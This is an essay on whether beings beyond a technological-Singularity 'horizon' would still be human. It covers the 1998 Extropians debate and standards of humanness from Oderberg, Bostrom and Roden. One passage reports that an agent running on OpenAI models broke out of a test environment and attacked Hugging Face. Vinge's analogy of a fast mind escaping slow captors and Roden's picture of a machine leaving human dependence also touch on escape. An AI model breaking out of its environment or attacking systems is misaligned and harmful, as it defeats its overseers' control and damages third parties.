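# Judging whether a future with superhuman intelligence is still recognisably human

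## Where the idea of successive horizons comes from

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence appears and earlier models of the future stop working. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, began speaking about it in the 1980s. Some people who take the idea seriously think observers approaching the Singularity would face a single wall that nobody on the near side can see past, while others picture a series of horizons. A horizon here is the limit of what a given observer can foresee or understand, and they expect each one to recede as observers become more capable.

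The second picture, of successive horizons, developed in an email debate in September 1998. It raises a problem that hardly comes up in the first. If people change as they pass one horizon after another, someone has to judge whether the resulting beings are still human. A being descended from humans or made by them, and far more capable than any present human, is usually called a "posthuman". Calling it that doesn't settle whether it is also human.

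### The wall

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, told a NASA symposium that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. In another version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), he added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection works, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" trials in their heads. Machines that ran such trials faster still would, in his view, open a period as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals, and these new minds could build even better ones on a shorter timescale.

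Vinge thought that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, had felt the effect first. They could once place the unknowable millions of years in the future, but now their most careful extrapolations soon ran into "an opaque wall across the future". He took the word "singularity" by analogy from mathematics and general relativity, where it refers to a point at which a smooth model fails, but he did not mean that anything becomes infinite.

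Vinge distinguished two kinds of superior mind, and how opaque the wall is depends on which kind it is. Weak superhumanity is a mind like ours that runs faster. Vinge compared it to a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly than he does. The prisoner can plan for five years while less than three minutes pass for the captors, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. Strong superhumanity is a mind that thinks better than ours as well as faster. Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what that would be like, but he used a dog to illustrate the difference. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life.

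Philosophers would say that a dog's mind differs from ours in kind, meaning that more time, memory or teaching cannot close the gap. A faster copy of a human mind, or weak superhumanity, differs from ours only in degree. If only weak superhumanity were coming, events might move too fast for anyone to keep up, but a patient person could in principle follow the reasoning afterwards. Vinge's wall therefore requires strong superhumanity, meaning minds that differ from ours in kind.

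The idea of a wall across the future also assumes an observer who stays the same. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, and two of them, close interfaces between people and computers and the biological improvement of human intellect, change the people who take them. His best hope was that humans would become their own successors. An unchanged person may well face a wall. The argument of 1998 began with the question of whether someone who improves along the way faces one too.

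### What the word meant in 1998

The economist Robin Hanson wanted a focused criticism of Vinge's idea. In August, Hanson (1998) announced in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* that he had invited 34 people to write comments of up to 1,500 words. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists the invitees, who included the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson and I. J. Good, the mathematician who had first described an "intelligence explosion". Thirteen of the 34 commented, and Vinge replied to them. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could then join an open discussion on the Extropians list, an email list for people who hoped to use technology to go beyond human limits.

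The participants did not mean the same thing by "singularity". Anders Sandberg, one of the commenters, had already distinguished three meanings. In a *transcension*, human beings become something completely different and unknowable, through augmentation or the transfer of their minds to computers. An *inflexion point* is when progress that follows an S-shaped curve starts to slow down. A *prediction horizon*, which he also called the Wall, is the date after which people can no longer predict or understand much of what is going on.

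Transcension concerns what the later beings are, while the inflexion point is a feature of the curve. On the standard S-curve, L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), the inflexion point falls at time t₀, when progress has reached half its final level L, and this date is the same for everyone. The prediction horizon concerns what somebody knows, so it can fall at different dates for different people. Sandberg thought transcension the most dangerous of the three meanings, because discussions tended to stop once someone announced that nobody can know anything about a world after the Singularity. In his later and longer list, *Models of singularity* (2011), he credited the prediction horizon to Vinge and traced it to "our current limited knowledge and experience". He put the replacement of humanity by posthuman or artificial minds under a separate heading, "phase transition". The separation is useful because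 how hard a being is to foresee doesn't determine whether it is human.

Alexander Chislenko, another commenter, wanted to replace the word "singularity" with "Concept Horizon". He preferred this term because a horizon implies an observer, allows many points of entry, and keeps moving away from whoever approaches it. He no longer expected a single moment at which development would speed up without limit or break off unpredictably. He thought the singularity had already arrived for most people, because nobody had a good model of how modern civilisation develops and most people had never tried to form one.

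Hanson denied that there was any such horizon. In an exchange on the list that July, he wrote that insight into the future fades gradually, with no cliff beyond which people know nothing and nothing like the curve of the Earth to cut off the view. Leitl (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, quoted this and replied that someone who travelled through the Singularity would notice nothing unusual except that life grew more hectic, provided that their personality survived. An observer who did not take part would find the traveller incomprehensible afterwards. Leitl's reply already contained most of the horizon idea, and its condition that personality survive would later trouble Vinge.

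It was also unclear exactly what the observer cannot do. Sullivan (1998), in another reply under *Re: The Singularity*, pointed out that people in 1798 could not predict 1898 either, and took Vinge to be worried about a worse condition in which people cannot even imagine the possibilities. By 7 September Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and had little objection to the milder phrase "qualitatively less understandable". A wall that people can partly see through is much closer to a horizon, and the two pictures then differ in how much is hidden and from whom.

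### A horizon that moves with the observer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then writing about self-improving AI, proposed a way to count past horizons two days before the horizon idea got its fullest statement. *Singularity: Horizon* (Yudkowsky, 1998) divided history into five "Speed Phases", or sub-Horizons, each with a characteristic doubling time. The doubling time was eons for hunter-gatherers, millennia for agriculture, centuries for the age of the printing press and a few decades for industry. Yudkowsky expected the next phase to be that of collaborative filtering, software that would instantly find each reader the piece of information they most wanted, with a doubling time of years or months. He guessed that such a world would be as incomprehensible to people of 1998 as theirs would have been to Newton.

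Whether the present lies beyond the horizon then depends on who is looking. It does for someone from an earlier phase, while someone from a later phase would see the people of 1998 as "still plodding along". Yudkowsky added that modern people and ancient Greeks live in different Speed Phases but are still one species, so crossing a horizon does not by itself make anyone less human. But he did not count Transcendence, his name for the total remaking of the world by superintelligences, as another sub-Horizon, because minds running a thousand times faster would fit a year of technical progress into a few hours. His scheme therefore allows for several horizons followed by something like a wall.

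On 16 September 1998, Hanson complained that Vinge seemed to mean no more by "singularity" than that big changes will come when superhumans do. Mike Lorrey, a member of the list, replied the same day in *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds* (Lorrey, 1998) that people should think of a singularity as "the horizon of any man's vision of the future" and not as a place where they will one day arrive. He typed out a rough chart to explain this. Its horizontal axis is time relative to the observer's own present, so every observer stands at zero. Its vertical axis is "advancement". An S-shaped curve runs across the chart, labelled animal, savage, human and superhuman.

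The argument that goes with the chart has several steps.

1. Whoever stands at zero calls himself human. The labels mark distances from the observer and not fixed heights, so people far enough below him look like savages, and "superhuman" is always today's ideal of improvement.
2. As the observer advances, the curve contracts. Lorrey relied here on Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Changes that once lay far off arrive sooner, and the point that now seems incomprehensible comes closer.
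3. Approaching that point also amplifies the observer's intelligence. He can see further up the curve than before, and this offsets the contraction.
4. He therefore finds himself at zero again, still human in his own eyes, with a horizon still ahead of him. The singularity, Lorrey concluded, is always in the future and nobody will ever reach it.
5. If an observer can look further up the curve and still count those he sees there as human, he might also look further down and extend the name to simpler creatures, on condition that he and they can find "some means of communication".

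Lorrey applied the condition about communication to the beings below. Applying it in both directions gives a general proposal, the communication test, under which beings on two sides of a gap belong together as long as they can explain themselves to each other.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, for which Lorrey gave no rates. Suppose that advancement doubles every two years and that an observer can make sense of anything up to about a thousand times his own level. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so his horizon lies twenty years ahead. It lies twenty years ahead for every later observer too, because steady exponential growth looks the same from every point on the curve. Lorrey is right if growth follows this pattern. But if the first doubling takes two years and each one after it takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four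 years, and all observers face the same date however far up the curve they can see. Lorrey's description of a contracting curve sounds more like this second case, in which "never" is false.

A related difficulty is that Lorrey's curve extends a single axis of advancement past the point where Vinge expected the old measures to fail. Yudkowsky (2007), sorting ideas of the Singularity into three schools, remarked that extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099 contradicts the strong claim that nobody can see beyond that event.

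His illustrations are weaker than his argument. He supposed, without offering support, that the internet was "superhumanly incomprehensible" to some living people, such as a "tribal bushman". Such a person may never have encountered the internet but could be taught to understand it, which Vinge's dog could not. den Otter (1998) made roughly this objection within the hour, in a reply under the same subject line. He wrote that people with very different knowledge are still the same species and share the basic traits that make them human, whereas superintelligences would be like a completely alien form of life. He also preferred to tie the Singularity to the emergence of superintelligence, an event with the same date for all observers.

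Charpentier (1998) supported Lorrey in the same thread the next day, writing that there might be "a continuity" of horizons in every domain of human knowledge or ability. A person could then be well past the horizon in one field and far short of it in another. But Charpentier conceded that the change might still look like the end of history to him if it came fast or violently, or if neither he nor his offspring took part. Dees (1998), also in the thread, listed the century's nuclear, computer and genetic revolutions and judged that the changes still ahead were mainly "a matter of degree rather than essence". He suggested that people had perhaps been inside the singularity for some time and were already on the way down the other side, which in Sandberg's terms would put the inflexion point in the past.

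The reservation about taking part matters because only people whose own abilities grow benefit from Lorrey's third step. For everybody else, the curve contracts and nothing offsets it. Lorrey accepted this. He expected that each nation would contain groups incomprehensible to one another, and that people who fell too many software generations behind would become obsolete, though he promised them "niches and reservations". Den Otter was less sure that they would get niches.

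### Vinge's answer

On 19 September, Hanson (1998) forwarded Vinge's reply to the list in *Singularity: Vinge on "horizon" v "singularity"*. Vinge opens by conceding that a person who becomes greater than human would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon. He also liked that "horizon" implies continuing change. He still kept "singularity", for two reasons.

He thought the change was very likely to be about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human or, he added with a smile, a goldfish and a human. The word "horizon" reminded him of past technical changes, which people had absorbed because the human mind is innately flexible. He thought this one would probably be qualitatively greater, although "augmented participants might take it in stride".

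His other reason was identity. Saying that a person's horizon moves on assumes that the same person is there before and after. Vinge saw this assumption as a problem when a change is large or fast enough, and he compared the case to an embryo becoming a child. He was also thinking of distributed computer systems, in which processes come and go. If some of those processes had human-level power or greater, he expected strange things to happen to the notion of a lasting self, and he found it hard to describe the outcome as "us" moving along to better things.

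By this point Vinge and Lorrey agreed about most of what each observer would see. The person who changes sees a horizon, while the person who stays behind sees something much more like a wall. They disagreed about whether to give any weight to the changed person's own testimony. In Lorrey's scheme every observer calls himself human, however far he has changed. His sincerity is therefore no evidence that the claim is true, because he would make it in any case. The claim may be false if Vinge is right about size, and the person making it may not be the same person who began to change if Vinge is right about identity.

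### The same words today

The vocabulary has since spread from an email list to the heads of AI companies. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. His picture of progress resembles Lorrey's. He writes that the exponential curve always looks vertical looking forward and flat looking back, but is one smooth curve, and that the singularity "happens bit by bit". His counterpart to Lorrey's observers is a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago, who would think that many people today have fake jobs.

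But Lorrey's horizon recedes because the observers become more intelligent, while the horizon in Altman's essay recedes mainly because people get used to things, so that "wonders become routine". Someone can stop being amazed by a machine without understanding it any better. Habituation explains why life near a horizon may feel normal to people, but it gives no reason to think they could understand what lies beyond it.

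In July 2026 Altman went further, saying on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the remark alongside a similar one from OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk. Both remarks came shortly after an agent running on OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed, saying that a singularity would also require AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, whereas these models had been pursuing a task that humans gave them. As Quiroz-Gutierrez observed, anyone who holds Altman's gradual view can treat each new capability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. Lorrey's claim that it never arrives is just as hard to refute, and neither claim provides criteria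 for judging the beings that would exist afterwards.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also publishes a "time horizon" for them, but this measures how long a task a model can complete and is unrelated to how far ahead an observer can foresee.

### The order of the judgement

The 1998 dispute suggests an order for deciding whether those beyond a horizon are still human. The first step is to define "human", because Lorrey went by what observers call themselves and den Otter went by species membership. The second is to consider the capability gap, the difference between two beings in what they can do and understand, because Vinge's chimpanzee analogy is a claim about the size of that gap. The third is to check whether the analogy fits, since Hanson, Sullivan and Hal Finney, another member of the list, all questioned comparisons of that type. One can then apply Lorrey's condition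 and ask whether the two sides can communicate directly or, if not, through an intermediary who understands both well enough to convey meaning between them.

All of this deals with one gap at a time. In a long series, each generation may be recognisably human to its parents but not to people alive today, so the choice of judge needs a separate argument. Whole futures come last because they may contain beings from many stages at once, and the relations among those beings also matter.

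## Choosing what "human" is to mean

Lorrey and den Otter could have agreed on every fact about a superintelligence and still disagreed about whether it was human, because they meant different things by the word. People judging whether a single being is human have used at least six standards: its species, its capacities, its independence from human society, its descent together with what it calls itself, how ordinary people see it, and whether it can communicate with us.

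Three imaginary beings help show where these standards differ. The first, the descendant, is a woman born several generations from now, whose parents had her genes edited before birth. She reasons and remembers better than anyone alive today, and at 150 she is in good health. The second, the copy, is a computer simulation of one person's brain. It runs a thousand times faster than the original, so it lives through a year in just under nine hours, which makes it an example of what Vinge called weak superhumanity. The third, the machine, is a program that learned to converse by training on an enormous amount of human writing. It has never had a body or a childhood.

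### Species

Biologists have no single definition of a species. *Could there be a superhuman species?* (Oderberg 2014) cites a count of more than twenty. Many biologists treat a species as a lineage, a stretch of the tree of life that begins when one population splits off from another and ends when it splits again or dies out. They do so because evolution leaves no fixed list of traits that defines a species. Members vary, their offspring change, and some can lose almost any trait without becoming something else. Ancestry and breeding hold the group together. *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden 2013) explains Ernst Mayr's "biological species concept", on which reproductive isolation keeps sexually reproducing species distinct by stopping genes from flowing between them. Some philosophers conclude that a species is more like a family than a type, because a creature can belong to it only by being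 born into it.

Under a lineage standard, the descendant is human however intelligent she is, provided her population has not split off. The copy and the machine are not human, because no human parents produced them. But this standard makes a person's humanity depend on what other people do. If everyone adopts the same genetic changes, the lineage never branches, and on a strict reading it remains one species however much it changes. If half the population refuses the changes and the two halves stop interbreeding, the descendant belongs to a new species. On the strictest reading, so do the people who refused, because the old species ended at the split.

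Oderberg rejects ancestry altogether. He points out that physicists can trace how the chemical elements formed after the Big Bang, yet nobody defines gold by its history. Chemists classify it by its structure and behaviour, and he sees no reason to treat organisms differently. Genes matter to him only because of what they do. His own criterion is "morphology" in a broad sense that goes back to Aristotle, covering an organism's appearance, structure and characteristic function. From this he argues that technology could never produce a superhuman species:

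1. A human being is a rational animal. An animal is a living body that feeds, maintains itself, reproduces and senses its surroundings. Rationality is the capacity for abstract conceptual thought, which brings language with it.
2. Being a rational animal is enough to make something human, whatever its shape or ancestry.
3. A superhuman would only have more of what we have. It would know more, for example, or be stronger.
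4. No difference of degree changes a being's species.
5. The superhuman would therefore be human. To belong to a higher kind, it would have to lose its body and become a pure spirit, or go beyond reasoning as well and become something like God. Technology could do neither.

Oderberg invents an alien called Glog to support the second step. Glog has three heads full of liquid hydrogen, seventeen sense organs and a body of clay, and it feeds on helium. It also makes plans, asks questions and thinks about its own death. Oderberg thinks that once people had learned to read its microwave pulses, they would have no good reason to deny that it was one of them. He would call Glog a variety of human, much as a Great Dane is a variety of dog.

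The comparison with chemistry is weaker than it looks. Gold atoms behave alike whatever their histories, so knowing where one came from doesn't help a chemist predict anything more about it. But organisms inherit their features, so a biologist who knows an animal's ancestry can predict many that nobody has yet examined. Biologists therefore have a practical reason to classify by descent, whether or not they also want to vindicate evolution indirectly, as Oderberg suspects.

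The second step also has a gap. Oderberg uses "species" for any natural group of organisms at any level, including mammals. Hair, mammary glands and a few other features are enough to make an animal a mammal, but dogs and cats are both mammals and still differ in species. Humans and Glog could likewise belong to different species of rational animal. Oderberg denies this because he thinks rational animals already share the characteristics that matter most in how they live. That is a judgement about importance, and John Locke made a different one when he wrote that a rational parrot would be a person but not a man.

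The fourth step is an old scholastic maxim, which Oderberg applies without a separate argument. It fits badly with the human past. Our distant ancestors were not rational, yet each generation differed only slightly from its parents. Either many small changes added up to a difference in kind, or reason appeared complete in some child of non-rational parents. If small changes produced a difference in kind once, we cannot rely on the maxim to rule out their doing so again. Oderberg replies that nothing lies between humans and angels, so there is no further kind of embodied mind, but Vinge's strong superhumanity would be one.

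Roden imagines beings who share a rich form of thinking that uses no language, and who eventually lose the ability to hold beliefs that a sentence could express. They would have living bodies, so they would not be spirits, but they would lack what Oderberg means by rationality, so he could not call them human. He would have to insist that they were inferior to us, because he rules out in a footnote any superior animal that lacks reason. Roden does not claim to know that such minds are possible, but if they are, Oderberg's list of alternatives is incomplete.

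The descendant is plainly a rational animal. Oderberg would count the copy as a rational animal too, if anyone could make one, because he thinks a person needs sense organs and some body to act through, and that any such body would have the basic features of an animal's. This is a very broad use of "animal". If a silicon body with cameras makes the copy an animal, it is hard to see why the same body would not make the machine one. The machine's humanity would then depend on whether it thinks in concepts or only produces sentences as if it did. Without a body, the machine fits none of his categories, because it is a physical object, and so not an angel, but it isn't alive either.

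### Capacities

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Nick Bostrom (2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a "general central capacity" that greatly exceeds what any current human can reach without new technology. He lists three general central capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, and special faculties such as understanding music, humour or mathematics. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people.

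This standard is attractive because observers can partly check it. They can find out how long a being stays healthy, or how much it remembers, without knowing who its parents were or what it is made of. But the definition does not determine when someone stops being human. Bostrom wants to show that becoming posthuman could be good for people alive now. In his illustration, the reader first gains a clearer memory and loses a minor pain in the knee. Much later, at 170, the reader talks with friends in a language that grew out of English, about thoughts that unaugmented people could not have. Bostrom assumes that the reader remains the same person throughout. A posthuman in his sense can still be a human being, as a giant can, and he suspects that the word "posthuman" often causes more confusion than clarity.

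Under Bostrom's definition, someone who stayed fit until 200 but was otherwise ordinary would be posthuman. So would an alien who stayed fit that long, since the definition does not require human descent. The phrase "any current human" can be read in two ways. Readers who update "current" with each generation will always find the posthuman ahead of them, as Lorrey always found the superhuman. If the word stays fixed at 2008, a descendant who far exceeds the people of that year will count as posthuman even if all her neighbours are just like her.

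Roden objects that the definition is about gains in ability. He mentions the Borg, a collective in *Star Trek* that has great technical skill but whose members have lost the power to reflect and act for themselves. Such changes take away some of the abilities that Bostrom expects posthumans to have in abundance, so Roden writes of "alteration" rather than "enhancement".

Nicholas Agar, another philosopher, distinguishes moderate enhancement, which improves people's abilities to levels within or close to what humans can already reach, from radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond those levels. A drug that gave everybody the memory of today's best memorisers would be moderate. The descendant's edited genes are radical. The distinction is useful for deciding which technologies to permit, but it concerns the size of a change, and a large change does not by itself take anyone out of the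 species.

Roden reports that Agar made the connection in 2010 using Mayr's concept, proposing that posthumans would appear if and only if radical enhancement created reproductive barriers between the enhanced and everybody else. Roden replies that biotechnology can carry genes across such barriers, so the barriers may come to matter much less. He adds that the concept cannot apply to beings that do not reproduce sexually. It therefore cannot settle the case of the copy or the machine. Even among animals, a reproductive barrier may not mark a separate species. Oderberg cites the Ensatina salamander of California, a single species whose extreme varieties cannot interbreed.

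Both the descendant and the copy pass Bostrom's threshold. In one day the copy can do nearly three years of thinking. Wennemann (2016), in *The Concept of the Posthuman*, agrees that such a speedup would make a simulated brain posthuman, but adds that its model of cognition would remain human. The machine can draw on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Whether it passes the threshold depends on whether this amounts to memory and understanding in Bostrom's sense.

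### Independence

Roden's own standard begins with how humans developed. Dairy farming favoured people who could digest milk as adults, so a human invention changed human bodies. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon has proposed that early symbols had a similar effect on human brains. Even today, nobody can do arithmetic with very large numbers by instinct, so people learn routines such as long division and rely on a stored system of numerals. Roden concludes that what is distinctive about humans developed inside a network of people, languages, institutions and tools that now spans the planet.

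Roden calls this network the Wide Human. Anything that depends on the network to keep functioning, and contributes something to it, is a "wide human". Members of *Homo sapiens* are also "narrow humans", while mobile phones, farm animals and toothbrushes are only wide ones. Under his disconnection thesis, a being becomes posthuman when technical alteration allows it to leave the network and function outside it, or when it descends from a being that has already left. He also defines descent widely, so it includes artificial intelligences and synthetic organisms if some part of the network, or something that came from it, produced them by technical means.

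Roden models his standard on the way a new species splits from an old one. He argues that scientists explain the origin of species without mentioning essences, and that they should not need a human essence to explain the origin of posthumans. His standard also works for technologies nobody has thought of yet, because it makes no assumption about what posthumans would be like inside. Wennemann reads Roden's later book *Posthuman Life* as an attempt to conceive of an utterly alien being beyond our power to understand. But in the 2013 paper, at least, Roden holds that posthumans might be very strange but that there are no grounds for calling them uninterpretable in principle. *Disconnection at the Limit* (Roden 2018) restates the standard in terms of agents, so that a robot remains a wide human as long as it depends on its human-related functions to exist.

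One objection is that a standard which lets in toothbrushes has changed the meaning of "human", though Roden could answer by choosing another word. A harder objection is that something can depend on humans without being like them, and vice versa. A superintelligence that nobody could understand would be a wide human if it ran on human power stations and did enough useful work to justify its upkeep. Colonists on another planet, whose doctors had altered their lungs and skin so that they could live there unaided, might still tell jokes, bury their dead and quarrel about money. Yet they would seem to be posthuman if they and Earth needed nothing from each other. Counting them as human because they took a piece of the network with them would also let in a runaway machine that took human languages and mathematics.

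All three beings are still wide humans. Roden observed in 2013 that artificial intelligences were not disconnected, since people had to build and maintain them and other human artefacts had to power them. The same is true of the machine described here. It could become posthuman by acquiring its own power supply and chip factories, even if its way of thinking did not change.

### Descent and self-description

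Curt Adams, a member of the Extropians list, remarked that for most people something intelligent but "not human" is a monster. Robin Hanson, another member, replied that "transhuman" seems to mean something not human, and that these associations were perhaps the best argument against using the word.

Hanson extends the complaint in a later blog post, *Avoid “Posthuman” Label*. He thinks that talk of a natural progression from human to transhuman to posthuman casts our descendants as "others" who deserve less help and loyalty, before anyone has named a trait that would justify this. He quotes the bioethicist David Lawrence, who points out that people today are already post-Neolithic, post-Bronze Age and post-internet, and that nobody thinks those transitions changed the nature of their being. Lawrence also separates three senses of "human": membership of a biological species, membership of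 a community with a certain moral standing, and an ideal of what matters about those who matter. A speaker can slip between these senses without noticing, for example by calling people "no longer human" because of their genes and then concluding that they have fewer rights.

Hanson observes that people identify more readily with past versions of themselves than with future ones. Of those who imagine stepping into a *Star Trek* transporter, only half think the person who steps out will be them, but everyone who imagines stepping out thinks the person who stepped in was them. He cites no survey for these figures, so they are best taken as a guess. He says people likewise count their ancestors of the last million years as part of "us", although many of those ancestors might have rejected us. Our descendants are likely to be just as generous to us, and will probably refuse to be called "posthuman".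 He advises describing the possible descendants first, trait by trait, and only then arguing about which of them, if any, have become a "them". A phrase such as "enhanced human" suits this advice because it describes a change without implying that the result is no longer human.

However, if people looking back are generous and people looking forward are suspicious, neither opinion shows who is right. Self-description is even less reliable when the successor isn't biological. A developer can train the machine to call itself a language model or a person, so its answer is evidence of little except its training. The copy will remember a human childhood and will probably insist that it is human, but it would insist just as firmly if the copying had gone slightly wrong. The descendant can support her claim with ordinary biological descent, but for the copy and the machine, someone must first decide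 which ways of making a successor count as descent.

### Ordinary judgement

"Human" is an everyday word, and it may mean whatever competent speakers use it to mean. Ordinary judgement also has effects that no philosopher's definition has, because people decide whom to trust, hire and marry partly by whom they recognise as one of their own.

Social psychologists have found that people can deny someone's humanity by seeing them as coarse and animal-like or as cold and machine-like. In *Is the future more or less human?*, Wilson and Haslam (2009) applied this research to the bioethical debate about modifying human nature. They concluded that advocates and opponents conceive of humanness differently, and that each side's evaluation makes sense given its own conception. A memory implant, for instance, might make its owner less like an animal and more like a robot, so one observer sees a gain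 in humanity and another a loss. Wilson and Haslam analysed arguments and did not run an experiment, so their work cannot show how common either conception is.

In the first study of *Human or Robot?*, Castelo, Schmitt and Sarvary (2019) tested the reaction directly by asking people to judge consumers who used products to change their mental abilities. Participants tended to dehumanise consumers who had raised their abilities above normal levels, meaning that they denied them emotional ability and likened them to robots. They did not do this to consumers who had used the same products to restore lost abilities, so the technology alone cannot explain the effect. It seems to arise when someone ends up above the normal range, and the descendant is far above it.

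An enhanced person may also strike people as superhuman and less than human at once. *Served by a cyborg*, by Hess, Mende and colleagues, reports three studies of how customers respond to employees whose equipment takes their abilities beyond natural limits. It examines "superhumanization" and dehumanisation separately. MSI's research summary, *How Will Consumers Respond to Cyborg Service?*, adds that in settings such as healthcare, customers see these employees as less warm and competent, which may undercut their extra powers. These are studies of consumers and their satisfaction, and a patient can find a nurse with an exoskeleton a little robotic without concluding that she belongs to another species.

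Ordinary judgement is also an unsteady measure. *AI-induced dehumanization*, by Kim and McGill, found that exposure to humanlike machines can lower the humanity that people see in one another. Participants judged the machines less human than people, and their judgement of people then moved towards their judgement of the machines. One experiment, which had 451 participants according to the psychology news site PsyPost, used videos of a robot dancing, to suggest social and emotional ability, or doing parkour, to suggest less of it. It also varied whether the robot's abilities sounded moderate or superhuman, with infrared and X-ray vision among the superhuman ones. With moderate abilities, the dancing robot led participants to dehumanise people more than the parkour robot did. With superhuman abilities, the effect weakened and gave way to a contrast between robots and people. How human someone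 seems thus depends partly on which machines the judge has just been watching. In a society full of enhanced people and sociable machines, people might judge what is human differently from how they do now.

Ordinary judgement has also been badly wrong about who is human. Oderberg recalls that in 1906 the Bronx Zoo exhibited Ota Benga, an African man, alongside an orang-utan and a parrot. If being human depended only on popular opinion, Benga would have become more human as visitors' attitudes improved.

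On this evidence, most people would probably call the descendant human but expect her to be cold. None of these experiments involved a copied brain. Schmitt's *Robot Or Human?* describes an "anti-robot speciesism", a tendency to treat robots as fundamentally different even when nobody could tell them from humans. If Schmitt is right, improving the machine's performance will not persuade ordinary people who know where it came from that it is human.

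### Communication

People can apply the communication test drawn from Lorrey's condition without a theory of species or a list of abilities, even to a being they know nothing else about. One reason to take the test seriously is Oderberg's argument that a rational animal will want to know things, recognise others who might know them, and ask. He concludes that all rational animals can at least attempt to communicate with each other, and that failures will have technical causes, such as missing sense organs or insufficient intelligence on our side.

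Whether communication works as a test of who is human depends on whether beings must communicate in principle or in practice. If the ability in principle is enough, almost any thinking being passes, including one that no human will ever understand. If they have to succeed in practice, a newborn baby and a patient in a coma fail, though nobody doubts that either is human. Communication may be a good sign that a stranger belongs with us, but it cannot be required of everyone.

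The descendant passes unless her thoughts can no longer be expressed in any language she shares with us. The copy passes if it is patient, since it experiences our ten-second pause as nearly three hours. The machine converses fluently, so it counts as human if conversation is sufficient. Anyone who finds that absurd needs to explain what else communication requires.

### Where the verdicts differ

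| Standard | Enhanced descendant | Copied brain, 1,000 times faster | Machine trained on human writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species as lineage | Human, unless her population has split off | Not human | Not human |
| Rational animal (Oderberg) | Human | Human, if it has a working body | Not human as it is; arguable if it reasons and has a robot body |
| Capacities (Bostrom) | Posthuman, and perhaps human too | Posthuman, and perhaps human too | Posthuman if it really has memory and understanding |
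| Independence (Roden) | Narrow and wide human | Wide human | Wide human |
| Descent and self-description (Hanson) | Human | Probably human | Unclear |
| Ordinary judgement | Probably human, but cold | Untested | Probably not human |
| Communication (Lorrey) | Passes | Passes, with long waits | Passes, if conversation is enough |

Some of these disagreements are only verbal, meaning that both sides accept the same facts and would have nothing left to argue about if they used different words. Wennemann recommends treating such cases as the philosopher Rudolf Carnap treated "space", by defining several concepts and keeping them separate. The same woman can be posthuman in Bostrom's sense and human in Oderberg's, because Bostrom is describing her abilities and Oderberg is describing the kind of being she is. Roden and a taxonomist also agree on the facts about the machine, which has no human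 parents and needs electricity that humans supply.

Oderberg anticipates the objection that his question is only about words. He replies that if superhumans tried to dominate everyone else, the conflict would be a civil war within one species, and civil wars are more traumatic than wars against outsiders. But he concedes that people would feel this trauma only if they recognised their opponents as fellow humans. His reply therefore depends on whom people ordinarily judge to be human, whether or not his account of species is true. Whether being called human should affect how anyone is treated is a separate moral question.

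Other disagreements would remain however "human" was defined. Oderberg accepts the copy on the assumption that the simulation thinks and senses, and someone who believes it only imitates these processes has a factual disagreement with Oderberg. The dispute over whether the machine reasons with concepts is similar. Whether any part of the human network could live outside it depends on engineering and economics, and Roden expects people to learn little about the answer until a disconnection is close.

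The descendant raises the disagreement that matters most for the horizon idea, although she seems the easiest of the three cases because she is, or can be, human by almost every standard. Oderberg is confident about her because he assumes that every improvement on human reason is a matter of degree. But her mind might differ from ours in kind, as ours does from a dog's, even though she would still be someone's great-granddaughter. Whether it would depends on the size and nature of the capability gap, not on how we define "human".

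## Measuring how large a capability gap is

The gap between the enhanced descendant and people alive today has no size until somebody chooses a scale, and the choice can change which of two gaps looks wider. Suppose a thousand people take a test of 100 puzzles. The median person solves 50, the person in twentieth place solves 90 and the winner solves 99. On a puzzle that all three can solve, the median person takes 60 minutes, the person in twentieth place takes 50 and the winner takes one. The gap between the median person and twentieth place is therefore wider than the gap between twentieth place and the winner when measured by puzzles solved, but narrower when measured by minutes taken.

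| Scale | Middle to twentieth | Twentieth to winner | Wider gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 480 places | 19 places | First |
| Standard deviations | About 2 | About 1 | First |
| Puzzles solved | 40 more | 9 more | First |
| Puzzles failed | 5 times fewer | 10 times fewer | Second |
| Time needed | 1.2 times faster | 50 times faster | Second |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. The figures in the table come from converting ranks to positions on a bell curve, which is also how psychologists construct IQ scores. An IQ of 145 therefore measures how rare a person's result is, not how much more that person can do than someone with an IQ of 100.

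Ranks and standard deviations depend on who else is in the group, and they stop making sense far outside it. The physicist Stephen Hsu has calculated that genetic engineering could in principle produce people a hundred standard deviations above today's average intelligence. No human population has contained anyone close to that level, so the number no longer describes how rare a person is.

Time is a good measure of the capability gap for the copied brain, because its makers set its speed. But time can't measure the gap when one side would never finish the task. If Vinge's dog would never reach a human insight, the ratio between its time and ours has no finite value.

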